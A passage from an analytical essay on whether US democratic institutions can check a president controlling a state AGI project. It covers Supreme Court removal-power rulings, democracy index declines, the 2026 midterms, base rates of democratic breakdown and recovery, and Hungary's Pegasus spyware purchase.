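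### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He accused them of none of these and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 ruling that upheld this protection for FTC commissioners. The Supreme Court had been narrowing that precedent for years. During Trump's first term, it let presidents fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) recounts. The Court did not extend that power to boards with several members.

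On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 for Trump and overruled what remained of the 1935 decision. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, whether by issuing rules, judging cases in-house or suing. The FTC does all of this under about 80 statutes, so he concluded that the president must be able to fire its leaders at will.

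The decision formally covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Trump had already removed dozens of such officials, and in 2025 the Court let him keep Slaughter and a labour board member out of office while their cases continued. It later changed the law in his favour. In Hungary, by contrast, courts ruled against the early retirement of judges, though only after the government had filled many of their posts.

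The Court made one exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as a narrow one that faulted the administration for not letting Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to fire, argue her case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only the agencies that set monetary policy should escape a rule that supposedly comes from the Constitution. The majority has no very good answer, so it is hard to predict who else might qualify for an exception.

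It is also unclear how far down the federal workforce the ruling reaches. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that its language could give Trump direct control over almost every federal employee, although other precedents still protect them. Supporters of the ruling think the agencies were never really independent. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark that "independent" was always a bit of a misnomer. Trump welcomed the ruling as "greatly increasing Presidential Power", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

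After *Slaughter*, Congress probably can't stop the president from firing members of a board that makes or enforces rules for private companies, unless the courts decide that the board resembles the Federal Reserve. This limits the obvious way to protect a state AGI project from a president, which is to put it under a board whose members the president can't fire.

### The tariff ruling

The Supreme Court has been much less willing to side with Trump when he has claimed powers that belong to Congress. In 2025 he put tariffs on goods from nearly every country under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, but it doesn't mention tariffs, and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs.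 Two of Trump's three appointees joined the majority.

Trump called the ruling "terrible" and the justices "fools" and "lapdogs". He then imposed a 10 percent tariff on the whole world under a different law, the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff of up to 15 percent for 150 days, after which Congress must agree to extend it. He had lost a power with no limit on rate or duration and turned to one with limits on both, so he did roughly obey the Court. Nord and colleagues argue that the new tariff in effect circumvented the ruling, which seems too harsh. The check was weaker on speed, because the ruling came about a year after the first of the tariffs, by which time importers had paid more than $100 billion.

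Together, the two decisions give the president control of the people inside the executive branch while limiting the branch to the powers Congress has granted it. Other rulings fit this reading. In December 2025 the Court refused to let Trump deploy the National Guard in Chicago while a lawsuit continued, and in 2026 it upheld citizenship for nearly everyone born in the country, which he had tried to restrict by executive order.

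### Staff and spending

Trump has also changed who works for the government and how easily he can replace them. Nord and colleagues cite estimates that more than 300,000 federal employees left in 2025 through layoffs and resignations. Trump also fired inspectors general, the internal watchdogs who look for waste and abuse, at at least 17 agencies. In September 2025 a federal judge found that he had broken the law by firing them without giving Congress notice and reasons. The judge declined to reinstate them because Trump could have given notice and fired them again.

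In February 2026 the administration finalized a rule creating a category called Schedule Policy/Career for career staff whose jobs influence policy. It expected the category to cover about 50,000 posts. Staff in these posts lose the right to appeal against dismissal, though the rule still forbids firing them for their politics. Defenders say that a president can't deliver what voters chose if officials who disagree can slow his policies and keep their jobs. That is a real problem, and presidents of both parties have complained about it. But job protection also makes it less risky for staff to refuse an unlawful order, and the rule removes much of that protection from the people most likely to be given such an order.

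Control of prosecutors matters most here, as the record of India's Enforcement Directorate suggests. In autumn 2025 the Justice Department charged two of Trump's opponents, the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James. A judge dismissed both cases that November because the administration had appointed the prosecutor unlawfully.

Congress has lost more power over spending than over anything else. Under the Constitution, only Congress can authorise spending. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires a president who doesn't want to spend the money to ask Congress to cancel it, and allows the president to hold it back for 45 days. If Congress doesn't agree in that time, the agency has to spend it.

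In August 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel about $4.9 billion of foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, but fewer than 45 days were left in the budget year, so the money would expire first. That September the Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it. In a short, unsigned order, the Court said the act probably bars the aid groups from suing. If that view holds, enforcing the law would fall mainly to the head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

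Nord and colleagues contrast Trump's 225 executive orders in 2025 with the 49 laws that Congress passed, almost all on minor subjects. The count understates what Congress did, because one of the 49 was a huge tax and spending law. But its oversight of the executive weakened sharply. On V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, the score for investigations by Congress fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. The likelihood that some official body would question or investigate illegal conduct by the executive fell from 3.2 to 1.4.

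### What the democracy scores show

Three well-known measures agree that American democracy got worse after 2024 and disagree about how much.

The United States' score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025. Its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in 2025. Nord and colleagues call that year's drop in the score the largest in US history, in data going back to 1789, and say it returned the score to its 1965 level. A decline of that size took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán, and about a decade in India under Modi and in Turkey under Erdoğan.

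V-Dem's score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, while its score for judicial constraints fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, which V-Dem attributes to government pressure on the press, lawsuits against newspapers and threats to critics. Putting these figures into V-Dem's formula suggests that about half of the 2025 fall in the Liberal Democracy Index came from its electoral component, mostly because of reduced freedom of expression, and the rest from weaker checks and civil liberties.

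None of the decline in the US score came from the conduct of elections. V-Dem's experts reassess most election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 election, which V-Dem considers free and fair. The index could not capture pressure on the 2026 election as it happened, and it will not reflect how that election went until the next edition.

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, asks colleagues at American universities to rate US democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, the lowest since the surveys began in 2017. The group's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that the average had risen to 60 by July 2026, when 568 experts responded. That is close to the ratings experts had recently given Poland (63) and Mexico (60) and well below Canada's (88).

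The same survey asked which of four descriptions best fitted the country. Fifty-five percent of respondents chose free and fair elections with moderate checks on those in power, 41 percent chose unfair elections with weak checks, and 3 percent chose free elections with strong checks. The second description is close to competitive authoritarianism, so the profession is split on whether the United States is still a democracy.

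Freedom House, a research and advocacy group in Washington, scores countries out of 100 by having its analysts answer 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, each worth up to four points. The United States fell from 84 for 2024 to 81 for 2025, but Freedom House still rates it "Free".

| Measure | Before Trump's second term | Latest | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's LDI (0 to 1) | 0.75 (2024) | 0.57 (2025) | −24% |
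| Bright Line Watch experts (0 to 100) | 67 (November 2024) | 60 (July 2026) | −10% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 (2024) | 81 (2025) | −4% |

Part of the gap comes from how the scores are calculated. Freedom House adds up points, and a country can lose only a few of them for a passive Congress. In V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index (LDI), a third of the liberal component depends on the legislature, and the index partly multiplies that component by the electoral one. Anyone who cares mainly about checks on the executive, as a person deciding who should control AGI probably does, therefore has reason to give V-Dem more weight, though Freedom House might be better for judging how free ordinary Americans are.

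### Do the ratings just reflect the experts' politics?

American political scientists lean heavily towards the Democrats, so critics suspect that low scores under Trump measure how much the raters dislike him. V-Dem's March 2026 report gives them more reason for suspicion by calling the unitary executive theory a "fringe" doctrine, three months before six Supreme Court justices adopted its central claim. Bright Line Watch's own records also show that its experts tend to be too pessimistic when forecasting specific events.

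In 2024, the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng made a more general version of the objection. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic instead. Researchers from V-Dem answered that such counts miss the subtler ways in which leaders now weaken democracy, and that they had tested their own data and found little evidence of experts becoming more pessimistic.

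Several results are hard to explain by party loyalty alone. The experts' average rose by seven points between April 2025 and July 2026 with the same president in office. Asked in July whether votes in the coming midterms would be counted as voters intended, 82 percent were confident about the country as a whole, compared with 60 percent of the public. The public's average rating of US democracy was 52, lower than the experts' 60, and 32 percent of Republicans chose the description with unfair elections and weak checks, exactly the same share as among Democrats. (They may well have had different culprits in mind, since only 25 percent of Republicans thought elections were free of pervasive fraud.)

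The experts also predicted ratings for 2032. They expected 72 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, 67 if a Republican Trump hasn't endorsed wins, and 49 if a Republican he has endorsed wins. The gap between the two kinds of Republican is 18 points, compared with five between a Democrat and a Republican Trump hasn't endorsed. So the experts are reacting to Trump much more than to his party. A critic can still call this reaction political, and the survey can't settle whether the experts dislike Trump because of what he does to democracy or think he harms democracy because they dislike him.

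Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators disagree with parts of the institute's report, which they think uses inflated language and overstates the global decline. Yet they call the American drop "the big story" of the year, and note that only four of 179 countries had a statistically significant change in the Liberal Democracy Index from 2024 to 2025.

Anyone can check that Trump fired protected officials, that he withheld money Congress had approved, and that Congress let him, so the direction of the change doesn't depend much on expert judgement. The size of the fall does, and a bias shared by most raters could inflate it, as with India's score. The finding that checks on the president weakened sharply in 2025 may therefore deserve more trust than the exact comparison with 1965 or with Hungary.

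### The 2026 midterms

The midterms on 3 November 2026 were the first national test of whether these changes had affected elections. States run American elections under the Constitution, but the administration had spent much of the previous two years trying to gain influence over the process.

**Districts.** States normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade. In 2025 Trump pressed Republican states to do it early, beginning with Texas, and California's voters responded by approving a map that favoured Democrats. The Supreme Court then narrowed the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*. The Act had protected districts where minority voters form a majority. In Bright Line Watch's July survey, 4 percent of experts thought district boundaries favoured neither party.

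**Rules and voter lists.** In March 2025 Trump signed an order requiring people to prove their citizenship when registering to vote and restricting postal voting. Courts blocked many of its provisions. As part of a wider effort to pool government data, the Justice Department asked nearly every state for its voter list and sued the 24 that refused. In January 2026 the FBI searched an election warehouse in Fulton County, Georgia, a county at the centre of Trump's false claims about the 2020 result.

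**Observers.** The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe had observed every federal election since 2002. It was not invited to observe the 2026 election, according to *USA* (2026), which the civil society alliance CIVICUS published the day before the vote. The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors, its largest such operation, mostly to places that vote Democratic. After civil rights groups sued, the department told the court it would not use federal law enforcement or immigration agents as monitors. Some states planned to keep the monitors away from polling stations.

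The Supreme Court ruled against the Republican Party in one important case, *Watson v. RNC*, allowing states to count postal ballots that voters post by election day but that arrive later.

The Democrats won the election easily, although CIVICUS had predicted that it would take place on a "tilted field". They took at least 259 of the 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1990 according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). On election night they also had a net gain of four Senate seats, which gave them a majority of at least 51–49, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026).

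Trump's first reaction was mild by his standards. He said the Democrats "did a good job" and blamed his own party's candidates (PBS News, *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates*, 2026). In 2020, by contrast, he refused to accept defeat and pressed officials to "find" votes.

A losing party can also attack the step after the count, when local and state officials certify the result. *How Elections Are Certified in Battleground States* (Karalunas, 2024) explains that state laws require officials to certify and provide ways around anyone who won't. In Colorado, Republicans in six counties declined to sign off on the results, but this achieved little because the state had already certified them on 27 November, after an audit that compared a sample of paper ballots with the machine count. One of these Republicans, in Boulder County, said he was not claiming any evidence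 of wrongdoing, according to *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* (Robinson, 2026).

The president's party lost both chambers despite any tilt in its favor, and state officials counted and certified the votes without the president stopping them. That counts against the more pessimistic readings of 2025. It doesn't prove that the contest was fair, just as the AKP's losses in Istanbul didn't prove that Turkey's elections were fair. The Democrats might have won by more on neutral maps. The presidency was also not at stake, so 2028 will be a harder test.

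### What a hostile Congress can and cannot check

The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicts investigations in both chambers, and the Associated Press's *Democrats usher in a new era with their resounding sweep* (2026) predicts that Congress will reassert itself as an equal branch of government.

Congress can check the president in several ways with a simple majority. Each chamber can hold hearings and demand documents and testimony. The Senate can reject the president's nominees for agencies and courts, although acting officials can fill many posts for a time. Either chamber can refuse to pass his bills or to extend temporary powers such as the 150-day tariff. Either can also refuse to fund a programme, but a budget needs the president's signature, so a serious dispute over money usually ends in a government shutdown that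 hurts both sides.

New limits on the president are much harder to enact because he can veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In the House that means 290 votes if every member takes part, 31 more than the Democrats' 259. Robinson puts the Senate at 56 to 44 in the Democrats' favor, which would leave them 11 short of the 67 needed there. The House could impeach Trump with a simple majority, but removing him would also take two thirds of the Senate.

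The veto is a particular obstacle to repairing the effects of *Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress could still take powers back from the agencies or forbid an agency to act without a minimum number of members present. It could also require more than a simple majority for any agency decision, so that at least one member from the other party would have to agree. All of these need a new law, and Gorsuch pointed out in his concurrence that a president would probably veto any cut to his own regulatory power.

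Congress's investigations are also hard to enforce. If an official ignores a demand for evidence, Congress can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction platform, give a 63 percent chance that the department will decline to act on such a referral in 2027–28. Congress can sue instead, but the case may take longer than the two years before the next election.

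If legislative constraints returned to their 2024 level and nothing else changed, V-Dem's formula implies that its Liberal Democracy Index would rise by roughly 0.05, after falling by 0.18 in 2025. The rest of the recovery would have to come from the courts, a freer press and the executive itself.

The same limits would apply to an AGI project under presidential command. Congress could question the people who run it and refuse to fund it the following year, but it could not transfer control without the president's signature or a two-thirds vote. A system the government had already built and paid for could keep running during the dispute.

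## How often do established democracies break down, and how often do they recover?

Democracy has very rarely broken down in rich countries with a long democratic history, but it has usually broken down where backsliding was already under way. About half of the breakdowns of the past thirty years ended with a return to democracy, though most of those recoveries soon weakened.

### The record of rich, old democracies

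Income is the best-known predictor of whether a democracy will last. In *Modernization* (1997), the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi followed 135 countries from 1950 to 1990, counting a country as a democracy if it chose its government in elections that the opposition could win. No democracy fell when its income per person was above $6,055 in 1985 prices, Argentina's level just before its 1976 coup. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level. Of the 69 democracies below it, 39 fell.

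A run of 736 years without a failure doesn't prove that the risk was zero. If the true risk were 0.4 percent a year, such a run would happen about one time in twenty. Most of those years also came from the same group of Western countries during the Cold War, so they are weaker evidence than 736 independent trials would be.

Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, fitted survival models to several databases of democracy, some reaching back to the 1800s. These models estimate the chance that a democracy fails in a given year if it has lasted until then. His predictors included income, economic growth, years of democracy, earlier breakdowns and how democratic the neighbouring countries were. High income and long experience of democracy were among the most reliable predictors of survival.

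For a country like the United States, Treisman estimated the risk of breakdown at 0.04 percent a year using the Polity database's definition of democracy, and at 0.07 percent using V-Dem's. The estimate rose to 0.6 percent when he counted the loss of Freedom House's "free" rating as a breakdown. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times as likely to break down as the United States in 2018. The American economy would have had to shrink by about 62 percent in a year to raise the country's risk to that of Chile in 1972, the year before its coup.

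Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman found no breakdown in a country with an income above about $26,000 per person, or in one that had been a democracy for more than 52 years. Income in the United States was about $55,000 per person. But the $26,000 figure comes from Hungary, where democracy broke down in 2018. Even after adjusting for inflation, it is roughly twice the highest income at which Przeworski and Limongi found a breakdown, so the income at which democracy looks safe has risen as richer democracies have failed.

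Treisman also tested his models on events they hadn't been fitted to. Using data up to 2017, he listed the 20 electoral democracies most likely to fail in 2019 or 2020. The list included four of the seven that V-Dem recorded as failing. A simpler model, based only on income and the strength of the state, predicted 22 breakdowns from 2000 to 2018 on the Polity measure, and 22 occurred. On V-Dem's measure it predicted 19, but 40 occurred. Adding growth and signs of a fragile democracy raised the V-Dem prediction to 46, so the forecast depends heavily on which variables the model includes.

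Polity briefly stopped classifying the United States as a democracy in 2020. Under Treisman's model, the probability of this was about 1 in 2,500. He rejects the rating as inconsistent with Polity's own rules. He may well be right, but if so, mistaken ratings could also affect the estimates for other countries.

V-Dem now rates the United States an electoral democracy and no longer a liberal one. This is a smaller decline than a breakdown, but no country in Treisman's data was as rich when it lost liberal status, or had held it as long. The richest was Poland, at about $25,000 per person in 2016, and the one that had held the status longest was Portugal, which lost it in 2020 after 44 years. By 2018, the United States had held it for 50 years and had more than twice Poland's income. Its wealth and the age of its democracy may still prevent a breakdown.

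### What happens once backsliding has begun

*How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) estimates separately how often democracies begin to slide and how often sliding democracies break down. It defines a slide by V-Dem's usual threshold, a fall of 0.1 on the electoral index. From 1900 to 2019, 96 slides began in 4,374 country-years of democracy in which no slide was already under way, a rate of 2.2 percent a year. The rate was 1.7 percent before 1993 and 2.7 percent afterwards.

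By the end of 2019, 84 of those slides had finished, and only 19 (23 percent) had stopped short of breakdown. Later figures are slightly worse. *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience*, a 2025 V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, counts 49 finished slides since 1994, of which 41 ended in breakdown.

This is compatible with Treisman's reassuring estimates because the two studies use different denominators. Of 1,000 democracies that are not sliding, about 22 would begin to slide in a given year at the average rate, and about 17 of those would eventually break down. Those 17 are 1.7 percent of the 1,000 but 77 percent of the 22. Treisman's figures for the United States are much lower than 1.7 percent because rich, old democracies have rarely begun to slide.

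The 77 percent figure may overstate the risk of breakdown for a strong democracy that starts sliding. A country that scores 0.55 on the electoral index, just above the rough minimum of 0.5 for a democracy, would probably break down if it lost 0.1. A country that starts at 0.85 would have to lose about 0.35. Hungary started far above 0.55 and still fell below the minimum, but its decline took years.

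Boese and colleagues then looked for features associated with surviving each stage. Strong judicial constraints on the executive and long experience of democracy were linked to a lower risk both of starting to slide and of breaking down afterwards. Legislative constraints showed no clear link at either stage. Higher income was linked to a lower risk of starting to slide, though the evidence was fairly weak by the usual statistical standard. They found no effect of income on the risk of breaking down afterwards, but with so few slides to study they could have missed one.

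These results are mixed for the United States. Its courts are still a strong check on the executive by V-Dem's measure, and it has more democratic experience than almost any other country. But its wealth, which accounts for much of Treisman's low estimate, may offer little further protection now that its democracy scores have fallen. The Democratic majority in the new Congress may also help less than expected, if legislatures are as weak a barrier as they appear to be in the data.

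### Is the worldwide decline real?

These V-Dem figures depend on expert ratings, so the dispute over expert bias affects them too. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), reasoned that if leaders around the world were tilting elections in their own favour, ruling parties should be losing less often than they used to, but they found little sign of that in the previous decade.

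They couldn't rule out that leaders had moved to subtler ways of undermining democracy, but argued that existing evidence doesn't justify claiming a worldwide decline that only expert judgment can detect.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective indicators cover only part of what makes a country democratic. In Hungary, for example, Fidesz won elections in which the votes were counted honestly, but under rules it had written in its own favor. A list of election winners doesn't show whether a party won because of such rules or because it was popular.

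A third group tried to combine the approaches by predicting three well-known democracy indices from observable facts (*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, 2024). The predicted scores also declined, but later and less than some of the original indices. Freedom House's ratings fitted the observable facts especially badly. On this evidence, the world's average level of democracy has either stayed the same or fallen modestly. In his comment on the dispute, Treisman adds that some failures were to be expected because many countries became democracies after the 1970s while still poor.

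I think the V-Dem researchers are right that objective indicators miss a lot, but Little and Meng have shown that the size of the global decline is uncertain.

 

The dispute matters less for any single country. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng say all sides agree that at least some countries are backsliding or breaking down. If V-Dem's experts are too harsh, V-Dem has probably counted too many episodes of backsliding as well as too many breakdowns. Correcting this would lower the yearly rates but might not greatly change the share of backsliding episodes that end in breakdown.

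### From a yearly risk to a total risk

A state AGI project could last for decades, so a small yearly risk can add up. If the chance of breakdown is h in each year, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − h)^T. The total risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Yearly risk (h) | What it corresponds to | Risk over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
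| 0.07% | Treisman's US estimate, V-Dem definition | 1% |
| 0.1% | A cautious round figure for a rich, old democracy | 2% |
| 0.6% | Treisman's US estimate, Freedom House definition | 11% |
| 1% | Somewhat below the average for all democracies | 18% |
| 3% | More than twice that average | 46% |

Boese and colleagues recorded 65 breakdowns in roughly 4,800 country-years of democracy, an average of about 1.3 percent a year across all democracies.

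For a rich, old democracy with no sign of backsliding, 0.1 percent is defensible. It is slightly above Treisman's two lowest estimates, which allows for errors in his model. For the United States it now looks too low, because Treisman's data end before the sharp fall in US scores in 2025. About 1 percent seems more reasonable, although that is a judgement rather than a model's estimate. The opposition's victory in the 2026 midterms and the strength of the courts are reasons not to go much higher.

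A yearly risk of 3 percent would make the United States more fragile than the average democracy, an average that includes poor and new ones. That estimate makes sense only if one thinks the country is still backsliding. It could then be too low, since democracies broke down in 65 of the 451 years they spent backsliding, or about 14 percent a year.

Someone unsure which yearly figure is right should average the long-run risks they imply, weighted by how likely each figure is, rather than use only the most likely one. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the yearly risk is 0.1 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 3 percent. Over 20 years, the risk is about 2 percent in the first case and 46 percent in the second, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 46%, or about 11 percent. About 9 of those 11 percentage points come from the less likely case.

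Some scholars would raise the estimates because they think politicians and voters have become less committed to democracy. Treisman checked this against a large study of public opinion and found that falling support for democracy was associated with later decline in electoral democracies but not in liberal ones. The best study he found of politicians' attitudes covered Latin America, and its result depended on Argentina and Uruguay, where the danger came from radical armies. So there isn't much evidence for raising the estimates on these grounds, though there is very little good data on politicians' attitudes.

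### Breakdown is not the only risk

A democracy can survive electing a leader who tries to remove checks on their own power. Brazil elected Jair Bolsonaro in 2018 and voted him out four years later. Stanford FSI's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited* reports that Treisman thinks a breakdown of American democracy is extremely unlikely but considers an erosion in its quality quite plausible.

Democracies elect such leaders much more often than they break down. Nord and Lindberg found that 54 percent of democracies had avoided backsliding since 1994. The other 46 percent had backslid, a rate of about 2 percent a year over 30 years. Boese and colleagues found a rate of 2.7 percent a year after 1992, which implies a 42 percent chance of at least one slide in 20 years. Some of these slides began with coups, and the rate for rich democracies is lower. But these figures may also miss leaders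 whom courts or voters stopped before the scores fell enough to count.

For state control of AGI, the risk of electing a leader who would undermine democracy may matter more than the risk of democratic breakdown, because that leader would command the project while the country was still a democracy. A breakdown rate of 0.1 percent a year doesn't show that the chance of such a leader taking office is equally small. In most past cases voters had time to vote the leader out, and the danger of a state AGI project depends partly on whether they would still have that time.

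### How often do democracies recover?

According to Nord and Lindberg's brief, 54 percent of democratic breakdowns since 1994 ended in a U-turn that restored democracy. Counting the eight episodes of backsliding that stopped before breakdown, roughly three in five completed episodes left the country a democracy.

Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* cites two other statistics about U-turns. They seem to contradict each other, and both need correcting. The first is that nearly 70 percent of 102 attempted U-turns between 1900 and 2023 ended in democracy. The second is that 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture in the last thirty years had another autocratic episode within five years.

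The first goes back to *When Autocratization is Reversed*, a working paper by Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024). It lists 98 cases up to 2022 in which a country fell by at least 0.1 on the electoral index and then began a similar rise within five years of the decline ending. Only 50 of them, or 51 percent, ended as democracies. The figure close to 70 percent is the share that returned to roughly their earlier level, 68 out of 98. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, by Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), points out that 36 of those 68 started and ended as non-democracies. The later count has only four more cases, too few to raise 51 percent to 70 by themselves.

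Scheppele also reports that of 39 countries that made a U-turn after their democracy broke down, 33 became democracies again. This fits the working paper, where nearly all such countries did. But 33 of 39 isn't the recovery rate for all breakdowns, because the 39 exclude countries such as Turkey, where democracy broke down and no U-turn followed.

The 90 percent figure comes from Bianchi and colleagues. They looked at 21 countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and asked whether each kept its regained level of democracy for five years. Five of the recoveries were too recent to judge. Only two of the other 16 lasted, so 14 of 16, or 88 percent, did not. (The published success rate of 10.5 percent is 2 out of 19, which doesn't match these counts, but the difference is small.)

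"Another autocratic episode" overstates what happened in those countries. Bianchi and colleagues counted a recovery as lost if the electoral index fell by more than 0.05 within five years. V-Dem requires a fall twice as large to count a new episode, and 0.05 is close to the uncertainty in India's score for a single year. Some of the 14 may therefore have suffered only a minor setback. Still, the two successes, Mali and Malawi, had both stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

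Once corrected, the two findings are consistent, as Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) also concluded after re-examining the data. Countries often return to democracy, but that democracy is often weak and unstable. Different definitions of recovery explain much of the remaining disagreement. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues found that 93 percent of turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy, but a country that fell from 0.80 and climbed back to 0.71 would count as restored. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) reports that only four of the 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 have reversed the decline.

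Many older U-turns also provide little evidence about recovery from executive aggrandizement. They include Denmark after the German occupation and Turkey after the 1980 coup. Removing an occupying army or a junta is different from replacing judges and officials whom an elected leader appointed legally.

Democracies seem more likely to recover when a decline is stopped early. In the average turnaround, the decline lasted about three years and recovery took about six, including a period with little change. Nord and Lindberg found that no democracy had returned to its previous level after declining for more than ten years, though Bolivia's case was still undecided. The delay itself may not be what prevents recovery, since leaders who last ten years are often those who were hardest to remove from the start. All these rates also predate AGI, so they could be a poor guide to what happens after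 it.

Bianchi and colleagues give several reasons why recoveries fade. The old leader's appointees stay in office and obstruct reform. The new leaders find the powers they inherited useful. Zambia's Hakainde Hichilema, whom the previous government had jailed, won the presidency in 2021 promising democratic reform. After some early changes, his government began to obstruct opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Foreign support for democracy has also weakened.

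### Hungary after Orbán

Hungary is the most important current test of whether a democracy can recover from a long decline. Fidesz had governed for 16 years, well past the ten-year mark, when it lost the election of April 2026. The winner, Péter Magyar, was almost unknown three years earlier. He campaigned against corruption and promised better public services, a return to the European mainstream and the recovery of EU funds.

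With 71 percent of the seats, Magyar's party, Tisza, can amend the constitution on its own. Nord and Lindberg recommend broad opposition coalitions, but in Hungary a six-party alliance lost in 2022 and a single new party won four years later.

Magyar won the election, but many of Orbán's long-term appointees stayed in office, so he did not control the whole state. The treasury was also nearly empty. Scheppele points out that a new leader has no replacement government or judiciary to bring in, and has to work with the people already there.

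Magyar took office in May. In *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, Carothers (2026) judged the government's first four months favourably overall. It had closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had used to intimidate civil society groups, and set up an agency with broad powers to investigate the misuse of public assets and recover them. Hungary was also joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Orbán had refused to join it. Carothers expects recovering the money to be slow, partly because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal.

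Tisza's two-thirds majority makes repair easier, because the government can change the constitution without a coalition partner's consent. It could quickly remove Orbán's judges and officials before their terms end, but that would repeat what Orbán did with his own two-thirds majority. If it waits for their terms to run out, they could obstruct it for years. The safest course is probably to use the majority to create appointment rules that also bind Tisza, such as requiring the opposition's agreement to new judges. Even those rules would last only until another party won two thirds of the seats.

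Poland shows what happens without such a majority. The Law and Justice party (PiS) took control of public broadcasting and packed the Constitutional Tribunal after winning power in 2015, but it lost its majority in the 2023 election, before democracy had broken down by V-Dem's measure. Donald Tusk's new government then tried to reform the tribunal and the public media, but President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, blocked reforms by vetoing bills or referring them to the tribunal itself. Karol Nawrocki, also backed by PiS, won the election to succeed Duda in June 2025, so the government still faces a hostile president and lacks the votes in parliament to override his vetoes.

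## What have backsliding governments done with surveillance and data systems?

Surveillance and data systems are the closest existing parallel to a state-controlled AGI, because governments build them for widely accepted purposes and then leave them to their successors. In the United States, a later government has turned such a system on its opponents, which is the danger people usually warn about. In Hungary and Turkey, the same government that acquired the system misused it. The evidence from India is less clear.

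### Pegasus in Hungary

Pegasus is spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, which says it sells only to states. It can read everything on a phone and switch on the microphone and camera. Direkt36's *How Pegasus was brought to Hungary* traces the purchase to a closed meeting of parliament's national security committee on 11 October 2017. The intelligence services wanted to buy a phone-hacking technology, which they did not name, without a public tender. Opposition members voted for the purchase along with everyone else, as they usually did when the services made a good technical case. The software cost about €6 million.

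At first the services could monitor only 50 phones at a time, and later a few dozen more. Because of this quota and the cost, officers used Pegasus only in priority cases and with approval from the top. Few of their colleagues knew about it. A former law enforcement officer told Direkt36 that if more had known, everyone would have asked for it.

Under a law that a Socialist-led coalition had passed in 1995, each use of secret surveillance in Hungary needed permission from a judge or, in most national security cases, from the justice minister. In January 2016, in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary*, the European Court of Human Rights found these safeguards inadequate. Statewatch's *Hungarian legislation on secret anti-terrorist surveillance does not have sufficient safeguards* reports that the court objected to the executive alone deciding whether to order such surveillance. Hungary still bought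 Pegasus the following year. Almost seven years after the judgment became final, it had not changed the law, according to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance*.

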